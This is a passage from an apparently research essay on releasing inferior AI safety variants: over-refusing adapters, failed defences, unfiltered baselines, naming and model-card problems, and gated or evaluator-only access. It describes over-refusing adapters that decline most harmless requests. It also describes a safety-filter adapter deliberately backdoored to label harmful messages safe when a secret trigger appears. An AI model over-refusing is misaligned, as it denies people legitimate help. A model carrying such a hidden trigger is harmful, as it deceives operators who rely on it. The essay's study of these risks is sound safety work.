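Much of the dispute over open weights is about benefits, such as competition and wider access to AI, that don't affect the estimate of added risk. That estimate does depend on whether withholding works, and Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observe in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that people disagree about this. Sceptics expect another group to release the same thing anyway, while others think that even a delay gives defenders useful time. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

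Shevlane and Dafoe reject the sceptics' argument as a reason to publish. They also reject the argument that a publication adds little to what is already available, which is the basis of the subtraction. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For adapters on public models, both approaches usually give the same answer. Even if every team released its over-refusing adapters, a misuser would still prefer the base models. The two approaches can disagree about baselines trained from scratch. Suppose each team may publish a baseline that scores up to three points above the best public model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After five such releases, the best public model could score 15 points higher than the original best. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal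 risk.

A team can set a ceiling on V, above which it won't publish the weights whatever else is available. Tse and colleagues would make such limits depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm, for instance on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. A safety team can measure its own model, but it will need outside experts to judge whether those protections are good enough. Most adapters on small public models will be far below any sensible ceiling, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for releases well behind the frontier.

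## Estimating the risk that someone deploys the wrong variant

Publishing a variant can also harm well-intentioned users, who may deploy the wrong one without ever seeing its makers' warning. When a developer looks for a safer open model for a company's chatbot, the warning can get lost at several points between the first search and the finished product.

### Choosing a model by its name

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public model repositories in February 2026. Users can sort search results by downloads or likes, so a developer will probably look at popular models first. This gives some protection against deploying the wrong variant, because most models attract little attention. Of 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and not very small, only 7% had two or more likes.

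Popular models aren't always good ones. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested the 500 most-downloaded models for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Downloads correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.27 at most). About 88% of the models' developers overstated performance in their model cards.

Model names often leave out what the developer needs to know. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) reports 148 naming practices among 52,227 language models. Makers stated what kind of change they had made to the original model in only 17% of the releases. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that 85% of 14,296 names included the model's architecture but only 11% included a version. Of the 108 users surveyed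 for that paper, 48% thought a name should include the version.

Neither study dealt specifically with safety variants, whose names can be even harder to understand. One of the Deep Ignorance models is called "deep-ignorance-unfiltered-cb-lat". It has two added safeguards and one of the lowest scores for unwanted biological knowledge, but a newcomer who doesn't know that "cb" and "lat" stand for circuit breaking and latent adversarial training will notice only the word "unfiltered".

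Developers who choose a model from a leaderboard may also deploy the wrong variant, because the ranked version is not always the one available for download. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a model with that name ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, so people who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a different model.

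Readers of a safety paper could make the same mistake. On Llama, Chua and colleagues report the best attack score for HARC with a second round of training, but the adapter Microsoft released is HARC without that second round. Someone who remembered only the name and the better score would overestimate how well the released adapter resists attacks.

### Whether the card contains a warning and anyone reads it

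Many models have no card. *PTMPicker* (2025), a paper on choosing models, collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face, and only 47% had a card with anything in it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models in October 2022. But the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so a developer who picks a popular model will usually find a card.

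The model card may still lack a warning. Only 17.4% of the cards that Liang and colleagues examined had a section on limitations, though the share was 39% among the top 100. Kadasi and colleagues checked 500 models by hand and found that 96% had no information on bias, risks and limitations.

About 40% of the 100 cards examined for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) didn't cover uses for which the model was unsuitable. That is a smaller share than in the older sample, but the samples and criteria differ too much to prove that cards have improved.

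Some warnings are also too vague to act on. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) analyses 108 suggestions from model makers to developers for reducing risk. About 30% were to assess the risks of the developer's own use, and about 15% were to train the model further. The chatbot developer wouldn't learn from such advice that the same team had published a better variant.

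Finding out how many people read the cards is harder. When Jiang and colleagues asked users how they would notice that a model had the wrong name, 36 of the 52 who answered mentioned reading the card or other information supplied with the model, and 24 mentioned inspecting the model itself. These users were probably unusually careful, because fewer than 5% of those invited gave a usable response to the survey, and this question was for respondents who thought they would notice a mistake.

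An experiment by Liang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately, which suggests that some people take the card into account. The experiment doesn't show whether they read as far as the warnings.

### Copying the loading code

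Even a careful model card can mislead. EleutherAI uses the same card for all the Deep Ignorance models, so a visitor to the page for the model trained on unfiltered data reads that filtering prevents undesirable knowledge and makes models resistant to tampering. The card lists this model as an unfiltered baseline, but the visitor has to find its name in a table. The warning against deployment comes after the sample code and two tables of models.

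The page also contains two sets of code that load different models. At the top, Hugging Face automatically provides code for loading the page's own model, which is unfiltered, and for running it as a service. Further down, EleutherAI's sample code loads a filtered model. A developer who reads about tamper resistance and then copies the code at the top will get a model without that protection.

In this case the developer would probably notice quickly, because the model doesn't follow instructions and often repeats itself. The page also showed only 225 downloads in a month, some of them probably automated, so few people are at risk.

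A researcher could make the opposite mistake by copying EleutherAI's sample code and loading a filtered model when they wanted the unfiltered baseline. They might not notice, because the model would still produce plausible test scores. If they then compared it with another filtered model, the two would score about the same, and they might conclude that filtering has no effect.

Once the developer has copied the code, the program fetches the weights by name and runs them without displaying the card or a warning. Hugging Face's code for the unfiltered model doesn't specify a version, so it loads whichever one is current. Makers sometimes replace the weights without announcing it. Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files did not appear in the version name or the documentation. EleutherAI's sample code names a particular checkpoint, which makes an unnoticed change less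 likely.

A developer could also combine an adapter with the wrong base model. Chua and colleagues write "Llama-3.1-8B" throughout their paper but explain in a footnote that they mean the version trained to follow instructions. Meta also publishes a version without that training. The two have the same structure, so an adapter made for one will load on the other without an error message, but the paper's scores would not apply to the combination.

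### Converting and merging models

Developers often convert a model before using it, commonly by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Many people then upload the converted copy under their own account. They decide what goes in its model card, so the card includes the original warning only if they repeat it.

Hugging Face displays a family tree that shows which model each one came from, so a developer who found a converted copy could follow the tree back to the original card. But the page for the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model has no tree, because the entry lists the model as its own base and the site can't process the loop.

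Merging makes the history harder still to follow. In the simplest kind of merge, a developer takes two models with the same structure and averages their weights:

merged weights = (1 − w) × weights of model A + w × weights of model B

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model produces toxic text, fell as the base model's share rose, then levelled off at about the base model's own score. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

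The researchers argue that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, though their two pairs of models are too few to show that it holds for every merge. It is much less reassuring for an honest user, who may believe the merged model has kept all its safety training.

Merging can also improve safety. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ways to restore safety lost in later training by merging models. It recommends testing merged models with standard benchmarks and deliberate attacks, and cites evidence that a merged model's safety may depend on which of its capabilities is in use. A developer therefore can't judge a merged model's safety from the safety of the models it combines, even if its model card lists them all.

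### Renting a model from another host

The developer may not download anything, because companies rent out access to models that other people have published. FriendliAI, one such company, has a catalogue page for an adapter that makes Olmo-3-7B-Instruct classify messages as safe or unsafe. Its maker trained it on 1,000 examples to call harmful messages safe whenever they contain a secret trigger. The maker published it so that other researchers could test ways of detecting such hidden faults, which are called backdoors.

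FriendliAI reproduces the maker's model card in full, including the statement that any use as a working safety filter is out of scope and the warning that the adapter may have become less reliable even without the trigger. But the page opens with an offer to run the model on a dedicated processor "with unmatched speed and reliability at scale", and the card's warnings come much further down. Even if the developer reads the whole page, a colleague who later takes over the finished system won't see the warnings there, because the service returns only the word "safe" or "unsafe".

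The page shows that a company offers to run the adapter, but not that anyone has used it as a filter. It is still a useful example for teams deciding whether to publish a faulty model, because they can't control where their warning will appear or what will appear above it.

### Working out the expected cost

A team can combine these risks in a rough estimate:

expected cost = number of deployments × chance of choosing the wrong variant × cost of each wrong deployment

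Suppose Chua's team had published its RepBend adapter for Llama, which refuses far too much, alongside the HARC adapter. Suppose also that 1,000 organisations had then deployed one of the two, and that 1% of them, or ten, had chosen RepBend by mistake. If each of the ten received 1,000 harmless requests a day and took two days to correct the mistake, the wrong adapter would have handled 20,000 harmless requests. These figures are invented, and the chance of choosing wrongly is especially hard to estimate.

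RepBend refused 87.8% of the XSTest prompts and HARC refused 3.5%. Applying that 84.3-point difference to all 20,000 requests would give 16,860 extra refusals. But most people seldom ask dangerous-looking questions like those in XSTest. The over-refusing model by Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, refused harmless jailbreak-style prompts more than twice as often as plain ones.

RepBend's scores on ability tests give a rough idea of how often it would refuse ordinary requests. If refusals caused the whole drop in a score and were spread evenly over the questions, the share of extra refusals would be 1 − (RepBend's score ÷ HARC's score). RepBend solved 61.6% of the programming problems and HARC solved 61.0%, so RepBend apparently refused very few of them. On school mathematics, RepBend scored 66.0% and HARC 75.6%, which gives 13% extra refusals. On IFEval, which tests instruction following,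 the scores were 26.8% and 51.2%, which gives 48%. These shares are too high if RepBend also lost points by giving worse answers.

The table assumes that 5% of the 20,000 requests look as dangerous as XSTest prompts and that the rest resemble one of the three ability tests. It counts one minute of a user's time for each extra refusal.

| What most requests resemble | Extra refusals per 100 requests | Total extra refusals | Time lost |
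|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 4.2 | 843 | 14 hours |
| School mathematics | 16.6 | 3,313 | 55 hours |
| IFEval instructions | 49.8 | 9,963 | 166 hours |
| XSTest prompts only | 84.3 | 16,860 | 281 hours |

Under these assumptions, using the XSTest rate for all requests would overstate the harm by a factor of 1.7 to 20, depending on what the chatbot is for. A team should therefore estimate it from requests like those its users will send.

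The actual harm would probably be lower than the table's estimate, because an organisation that tested the RepBend adapter with a few ordinary questions would often notice the problem before launch. A milder fault could do more harm if it took longer to notice. If a variant refused only five extra requests in every 100 and nobody noticed for a year, the same ten deployments would produce 182,500 extra refusals.

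### Faults that users don't report

People who get a needless refusal can complain, and the operator can then replace the adapter. But someone whose harmful request is answered has no reason to report the mistake, so a safety filter that misses harmful messages can stay in use for a long time.

STAR-1, one of the defences that Ri and colleagues tested, raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-OSS-20B answered by about 45 percentage points, but it also reduced needless refusals. The increase in harmful answers would be hard to notice, because an operator who installed STAR-1 to make the model safer would receive fewer complaints and might think it was working well.

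Suppose ten organisations made this mistake, each received ten harmful requests a day, and nobody noticed for 180 days. The model would answer about 8,100 more harmful requests than without the defence. That is fewer than the 9,963 extra refusals in the table's IFEval row, but a harmful answer can do far more harm than wasting a minute of someone's time. The estimate is probably too high, because Ri's team used unusually difficult harmful prompts.

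Operators can find many of these faults by testing a model with harmful prompts when they install it. Given 100 prompts like those in Ri's test, the model with STAR-1 would answer about 72, compared with 27 for the untreated model. Operators of a guard model should also check that it still uses all its labels. If they send messages labeled "controversial" to human reviewers, an adapter like Jha's, which stopped using that label, would leave the reviewers with nothing to check.

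The adapter in FriendliAI's catalogue could pass such a test, because its hidden fault appears only when a message contains the trigger. An honest user would have little protection except the warning on the card. A team should therefore be more cautious about publishing a variant with a hidden fault than about one that refuses too much, even if the over-refusing variant scores much worse.

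## Deciding how much to release, and to whom

Once a team has checked its leftover variants and estimated what could go wrong, it can decide how much of each to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya break such decisions into what to release, when, and to whom. They observe that researchers often don't choose the most open option, usually for practical or commercial reasons.

The table lists six options, from least to most open. A team that chooses one normally also publishes everything in the rows above it.

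| Option | What a reader can check | Cost to the authors | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary numbers | Whether the recommended variant scored better, and by how much | Minutes per variant | Almost none |
| Answers to individual test items | Whether the judge scored them correctly, and whether two variants fail on the same prompts | Storage, and a search for harmful text | People can copy attacks that worked |
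| Code, settings and seeds | Whether training the variant again gives a similar result | Days of tidying, then questions from users | Others can rebuild the variant |
| Weights for named evaluators | Anything, but only the evaluators can check it | Finding evaluators and agreeing terms | A leak from a small group |
| Gated weights | Anything, for anyone who gets through the gate | Handling applications for years | A leak from a large group |
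| Open weights | Anything, for anyone | A model card and occasional corrections | Misuse and mistakes by anyone, with no recall |

The risk of publishing a variant's answers depends on the variant. An over-refusing model's answers are mostly refusals, which don't help anyone cause harm, but a failed defence's answers include harmful text alongside the prompts that produced it. For a failed defence, a team can publish whether each attack worked and leave out the wording. Readers can then still run paired tests, but they can't check the judge's decisions.

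Seeds are the numbers that fix the random choices in training. They take no effort to publish, and without them a reader who gets a different result can't rule out a difference in seeds as the reason.

On Hugging Face, a publisher can gate a file by approving each applicant by hand or by admitting everyone who shares contact details and accepts the terms. Either way, the gate offers little protection against determined misusers once many people have access, because a single leak may make the file available to anyone. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, through carelessness, theft or intent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five evaluators and about 63% with 100 approved users.

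Access gates work better against honest mistakes than against malice. Everyone who comes through one has had a chance to read the warning, and a single leaked copy doesn't undo that for the other users. Before setting up a gate, a team should ask whether it is more worried about malice or error.

### When to go further

A team should move to a more open option only if

added scientific value > added misuse cost + added misconfiguration cost + added upkeep cost

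Upkeep covers storage, correcting the model card, answering questions and, for gated weights, reading applications. Nobody can measure all four quantities in the same unit, but a team can often decide without doing so. It can try to name a test that the more open option would allow and the current one wouldn't, and someone likely to run it. If it can't name both, it should keep the current option, even when the risk is close to zero, because upkeep still takes time.

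Starting with the least open option makes sense, since a team can always publish more later. But a team that considers only the next row of the table might stop too early. For a harmless adapter, finding evaluators and agreeing terms with them is more trouble than it is worth, while posting the file for everyone takes an hour. In that case, the team should skip the middle options and compare releasing code with releasing open weights.

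### Open by default, closed by default, or on request

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy does harm too. Whittlestone and Ovadya mention the danger of a few wealthy research groups and countries controlling advances in AI. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published by Thinking Machines Lab, a company that releases open-weight models, open weights let other people inspect and revise the choices a developer made in training. There is a further reason to be open about inferior variants, since the researchers who decide which comparisons to leave out also benefit if their recommended method looks good.

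People who prefer to keep weights closed by default point out that release is irreversible. The strength of this argument depends on whether the team would learn anything by waiting. Suppose a release is worth 10 units to science, but there is a 10% chance that it will do 80 units of harm. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 units on average. If three months of testing would show whether the variant is dangerous, the team could wait and release it only if it is safe. That is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average, minus the resources used for testing and the value lost to the delay. For an over-refusing adapter on a public model, the team would learn nothing new from the tests, so waiting would only reduce the value of the release.

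In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, who favoured different defaults for different materials. Of those asked, 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought so of the trained model. Most thought authors should be encouraged, not forced, to share models, though 59% wanted institutions to review work for possible harm before publishing it. The survey dates from 2019, so opinion may well have shifted, and only 17% of the researchers invited took part.

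Release on request has worked badly in other sciences, though it looks like a sensible compromise because researchers do no work until somebody wants the material and can turn down anyone suspicious. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023), Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen emailed researchers whose papers in leading journals described their data as available upon request. The emails appeared to come from people about to start a PhD, and researchers who didn't answer got a reminder a week later. Of 1,634 authors, 54% replied and 14% shared data or said they were willing to.

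Other studies found higher rates, though none of them comes close to what the phrase promises.

| Study | What the researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acciai and colleagues | Data described as available upon request | 14% shared or offered |
| *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* | Data from papers in several fields | 39.4% obtained, from 27.9% to 56.1% by field |
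| *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* | Data behind 473 papers | 105 datasets, or 22% |
| *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* | Unreported results and clarifications | 52% of 377 requests answered |

Researchers who offer to share data don't always send it. For another 39 papers in the social learning study, the original researchers said they were willing to take part but never sent their material. Data were also harder to get for older papers. In the comparison of fields, researchers obtained data from 56.0% of the more recent papers and 29.4% of the older ones. Asking is still worthwhile when there is no alternative, since the 377 requests let the researchers add 90 studies to their analyses.

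The requester's name may also affect whether they get a reply. Among authors who opened the email, those who saw a Chinese name from an American university were about 7 percentage points less likely to reply than those who saw an Anglo-Saxon one (95% interval: 1 to 13 points). Acciai and colleagues found no clear effect on willingness to share the data.

None of these studies tested requests for model weights, and a single adapter file is easier to send than a disorganised dataset. But the student who trained the adapter will eventually leave, and the laboratory may delete its files. A team that wants to control access should therefore replace release on request with gated release by publishing the terms, naming a second contact and promising an answer within a fixed time.

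### The ECAISA proposal

Navaie proposes a code of conduct called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Two of its eight principles apply directly to leftover variants. Under the transparency principle, researchers register their hypotheses in advance and release code, data, model checkpoints and evaluation tools before publication, unless they document an information hazard, meaning the material could help someone do harm. Under the reporting principle, they publish all results, including null and negative ones, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.

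Researchers with something to hold back can choose among four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Publishes code, data where the law allows, evaluation tools, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | Removes prompts, weights or attack details that could help misusers, and records why |
| L2, controlled access | Gives sensitive material to vetted replicators or testers under agreed terms |
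| L3, delayed release | Announces the restriction and the reason now, and releases the material when the risk has fallen |

The levels don't match the six options exactly. L3 is about timing, so a team could combine it with L2 by sharing weights with testers now and with everyone later. Gated weights have no level of their own. L0 lists only aggregate results, so a team following it literally could leave out the item-by-item outcomes that readers need for paired tests.

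A team that withholds something must list what it withholds, justify the decision, describe its precautions and how others can get access, and give a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie doesn't accept "available on request" as evidence of openness unless the authors specify how access works. The response rates above are a good reason for that rule.

When material poses an information hazard, a committee decides how much to release and to whom. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They fill in a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether precautions such as redaction would work, which disclosure level applies, and when to review the decision. The members then sign a public log entry that names the kind of material withheld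 but doesn't reveal its content. Anyone can challenge the restriction. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result. It would also be a lot of work for a student with one failed adapter, who would have to recruit two outsiders to withhold it but could post it alone. The form also doesn't fit more ordinary reasons for withholding, such as having no time to prepare the files.

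The evidence for ECAISA is limited. Navaie tested whether people could score papers against the principles, using eight influential alignment papers chosen as illustrations. A second reader scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the first reader's scores. Full reporting is the principle most relevant to inferior variants, and all eight papers scored zero on it. Nobody has shown that following the code makes research more reliable, and Navaie describes it as a proposal, not a validated intervention. A team can still adopt the four-part withholding statement, because it takes only a paragraph.

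### What companies do now

Thinking Machines Lab favours staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and checks the evidence each time. Stages could include access through a monitored service, further training on the company's own computers, and early access for vetted people working on defence. At each stage, the company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It says a model it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. It also says the stages must move quickly because AI is advancing quickly.

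The company released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained the model further to find out what someone could do by misusing it. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. When Inkling came out, Willison noted that a smaller version was still in testing and that the company would release its weights afterwards, which it did by the end of the month. Later models may not be open, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

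This approach suits a model that people want to use, because the benefit of releasing it openly is obvious. The benefit of releasing an inferior variant is often small, so low risk alone isn't enough reason to do it.

Inkling also shows that outsiders may be unable to test a design choice even when a model's weights are open. Each of its layers contains small components that mix information from neighbouring pieces of text. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that the release includes no ablation of these components, so readers can't tell how much they contribute. Few outsiders could retrain a 975-billion-parameter model without them to find out. If the company ran a smaller trial, readers would learn more about this design choice from a few summary numbers than from the finished weights.

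Companies with closed models often let outsiders test early versions that the public never gets. OpenAI reports in its GPT-4o system card, which describes the model's safety testing, that more than 100 outside testers tried snapshots from different stages of training and safety work between March and June 2024. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates. OpenAI says the practice dates back to GPT-4. Readers of such documents learn that less protected versions existed, and sometimes how they behaved, but can't test those versions themselves.

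These early versions can contain evidence that the final one lacks. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that recent incidents arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside the companies.

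In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has begun giving a team from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

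In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

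The main weakness of inside access is that everyone else has to trust the evaluator. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked for the full text of METR's redacted report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the text didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

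An academic team could adopt the best parts of these arrangements with little effort by giving a sensitive variant to two outside groups and letting them publish without the team's approval and state what they were not allowed to examine.

### An over-refusing adapter on a public 7B model

Chua's version of RepBend on Qwen-2.5-7B refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests. The team should first release the model's answers, which may be enough for RepBend's inventors to find out what went wrong, and then post the weights openly.

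Releasing the weights has modest scientific value, because a retrained adapter might behave differently from the inferior one that was tested. The risks are even smaller. Qwen is already public, so the adapter gives a misuser nothing new, and anyone who installed it by mistake would notice when they asked it their first question. Limiting the release to evaluators or gating access would only create work.

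If the fault were milder, an operator might not notice it for months, so the team should release only code and answers unless somebody has a specific test in mind. It should do the same if it has dozens of nearly identical adapters, because one example of each distinct failure is enough for most purposes. If the base model isn't public, the team would need to make a new estimate of misuse.

### A failed defence whose relatives are in use

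Suppose a team finds that its defence fails against a new attack, and a company uses a closely related defence in a chatbot it hosts. The team should send the company everything, including the weights and the successful prompts, and agree on a publication date, say 90 days later. On that date the team should publish the scores, the outcome of each attack, and a general description of the weakness. Before then, named evaluators can have the weights and prompts to confirm the failure.

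Most misusers would prefer the untreated base model to these weights, but withholding them still helps because someone who wanted to break the chatbot could practise on them without the company noticing. The team can release the rest once the company has changed its defence and the old attack no longer works.

If the company does nothing by the agreed date, the team should still publish the scores and the general description, because other developers may be about to adopt the same defence. It should withhold the prompts. The same applies if the related defence is built into weights that people have already downloaded, though the prompts may then have to stay private for years.

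The team can skip the delay if nobody relies on a related defence, or if the attack is a standard one that anyone could already run. In either case secrecy would protect very little, and open weights would let other researchers find out why the defence failed.

### An unfiltered baseline

O'Brien and colleagues were right to release the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model openly. The model is valuable for comparison and expensive to reproduce, and more knowledgeable models were already public.

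If a baseline contained more knowledge of a dangerous subject than any public model, the team should instead publish the scores and give the weights only to a few named evaluators. Gated access wouldn't be enough, because the concern is deliberate misuse, and with 100 approved users a leak is more likely than not under the assumptions used earlier.

Other researchers would lose a lot under this arrangement, since they couldn't repeat the main comparison. The team could partly make up for this by training and openly releasing a second pair of smaller models, one with the filter and one without, that both contain less knowledge than existing public models. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, so the evaluators should check whether the two pairs behave alike.

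The team should review the decision regularly, perhaps every six months. If someone else releases a more knowledgeable model, the case for withholding the weights becomes much weaker. But if the baseline is above an absolute ceiling of the kind discussed earlier, the weights should still stay with the evaluators.

### A deliberately backdoored filter

The maker of the backdoored adapter in FriendliAI's catalogue published it openly. Researchers need the weights to test tools for finding hidden faults, because they can't tell from scores and answers whether such a tool works. But it would have been better to require people to request access to the weights.

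Releasing the filter would add little misuse, because a misuser could easily prepare 1,000 similar training examples. The larger danger is that an honest operator will deploy the filter without knowing about the hidden fault. An access form with automatic approval would deal with that fairly well. Each applicant would have to tick a box confirming that they know the filter contains a deliberate fault and that they won't use it to protect anything. The form would take researchers about a minute, and the maker wouldn't have to read applications.

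The poisoned training examples should have the same access restrictions, since someone could otherwise add them to a new filter's training data without knowing what they were. The trigger should be public so that anyone who finds a renamed copy of the backdoored filter can test for it. Researchers can still evaluate a detection tool without giving it the trigger.

If the filter performed better on ordinary messages than other free ones, more people would be tempted to deploy it, so the maker should restrict it to named evaluators. Open release would be easier to defend for a collection that many groups use, such as the 56 AuditBench models, because restricting access would slow down much more research.

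## Naming, documenting and maintaining a published variant

A team that publishes the weights of an inferior variant has to make sure that people who find them know what they are getting. Most of that information goes in the model card. It has to make sense without the paper, which some users will never read, and the team has to keep it correct because copies of the weights may circulate for years.

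### What model cards were designed for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every model they release. The proposal was a response to faults that people had discovered only after models were in use, such as the failure of commercial face recognition systems to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. The proposed card has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It would give separate results for different groups of people, with confidence intervals where possible.

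Parts of the model card format suit inferior variants well. The section on intended use also lists uses the model is unfit for, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys, and developers can recommend a better model there. One of the sample cards compares an early version of a toxicity detector, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", with a much fairer later version. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend updating the card with each new release.

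But the model card is designed for a model that somebody should use. Mitchell's team meant it to accompany a model after careful review had shown that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. The card has no place for a verdict such as "not recommended", and readers can't tell from a version number whether the newer model is better. The caveats come last, too late for a warning that nobody should deploy the model.

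Hugging Face has since become the main place where people publish cards. Its *Hub documentation* discusses new templates based on the format, and the site lets publishers add metadata that programs can read. Cards are still optional, according to the site's *LLM Course documentation*. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which 32% specified a licence, 18% reported on bias and 14% disclosed their training data.

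In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate an inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, limitations for 17%, a safety-risk assessment for 10% and an intended use for none. The last result is probably due more to the program than to the model cards, because intended use was one of the recurring categories in the cards reviewed for *AI Transparency Atlas*. A team therefore can't rely on a program to notice a warning that appears only in a card's text.

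Few people download leftover variants, so their model cards are likely to be worse than most. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded ones.

### The MuVeraAI guard adapter

Jha's guard adapter, an earlier example of a failed defence, has an unusually good model card. Its base model, Qwen3Guard, labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that labelling texts only as safe or unsafe doesn't suit organisations with different safety policies. For example, a children's website might block controversial texts that a newspaper archive might allow.

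The adapter never uses the third label. Jha explains this at the top of the card, under the heading "Read this before using it", and compares the adapter with the base model on 2,275 test items.

| | Base model | Jha's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Safe items wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Items labelled safe | 1,290 | 1,191 |
| Items labelled unsafe | 863 | 1,084 |
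| Items labelled controversial | 122 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would probably install the adapter. Jha warns that any setting that treats controversial texts as safe would then stop working without an error message. Mozilla.ai describes such a setting on its documentation page *qwen3 guard*. Controversial texts normally fail the check, but they pass if the operator turns strict mode off. With the base model, turning it off would reduce the number of flagged items from 985 to 863. The adapter would flag 1,084 either way, so an operator who asked for a lenient filter would get one stricter than the base model's strict mode.

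Jha also compared the two models item by item. The adapter caught 117 unsafe items that the base model had missed, and missed 19 that the base model had caught. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance if the models were equally good at catching unsafe items. Jha doesn't give a confidence interval, but the published figures imply that the test had 1,256 unsafe items and that the gain of 7.8 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 6.0 to 9.6. The gain may be smaller on other texts, because the test appears to come from the same project as the training data.

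The figures also show that Jha counted a controversial label as a catch, so the paired test couldn't reveal the missing label, however many items it included. The missing label was visible only in the count of each label.

To find the cause, Jha trained three adapters. The first changed only the network's attention layers, which relate words to each other. The second changed only its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and the third changed both. All three lost the label. The first two changed different layers, so the choice of layers can't explain the loss. Jha blames the 11,272 training examples, which recorded safety as a yes-or-no value. This explanation is convincing, although training another adapter on examples with three labels would test it directly.

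Jha published all three adapters in separate repositories and listed them on the card. This is useful because the attention-only adapter also wrongly flags nearly twice as many safe texts as the base model. The verdicts on individual items are public too, so an operator can check whether the 19 lost items matter for a particular use.

The adapter's licence allows only research and evaluation, whereas the base model's licence permits commercial use as well. The restriction comes from the training dataset, whose research-only terms Jha passed on to users.

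The labelling could still be better. The name, guard-lora-t1c-mlp, doesn't indicate the fault, and Hugging Face's automatic loading code appears above the warning.

### The HARC ablation repository

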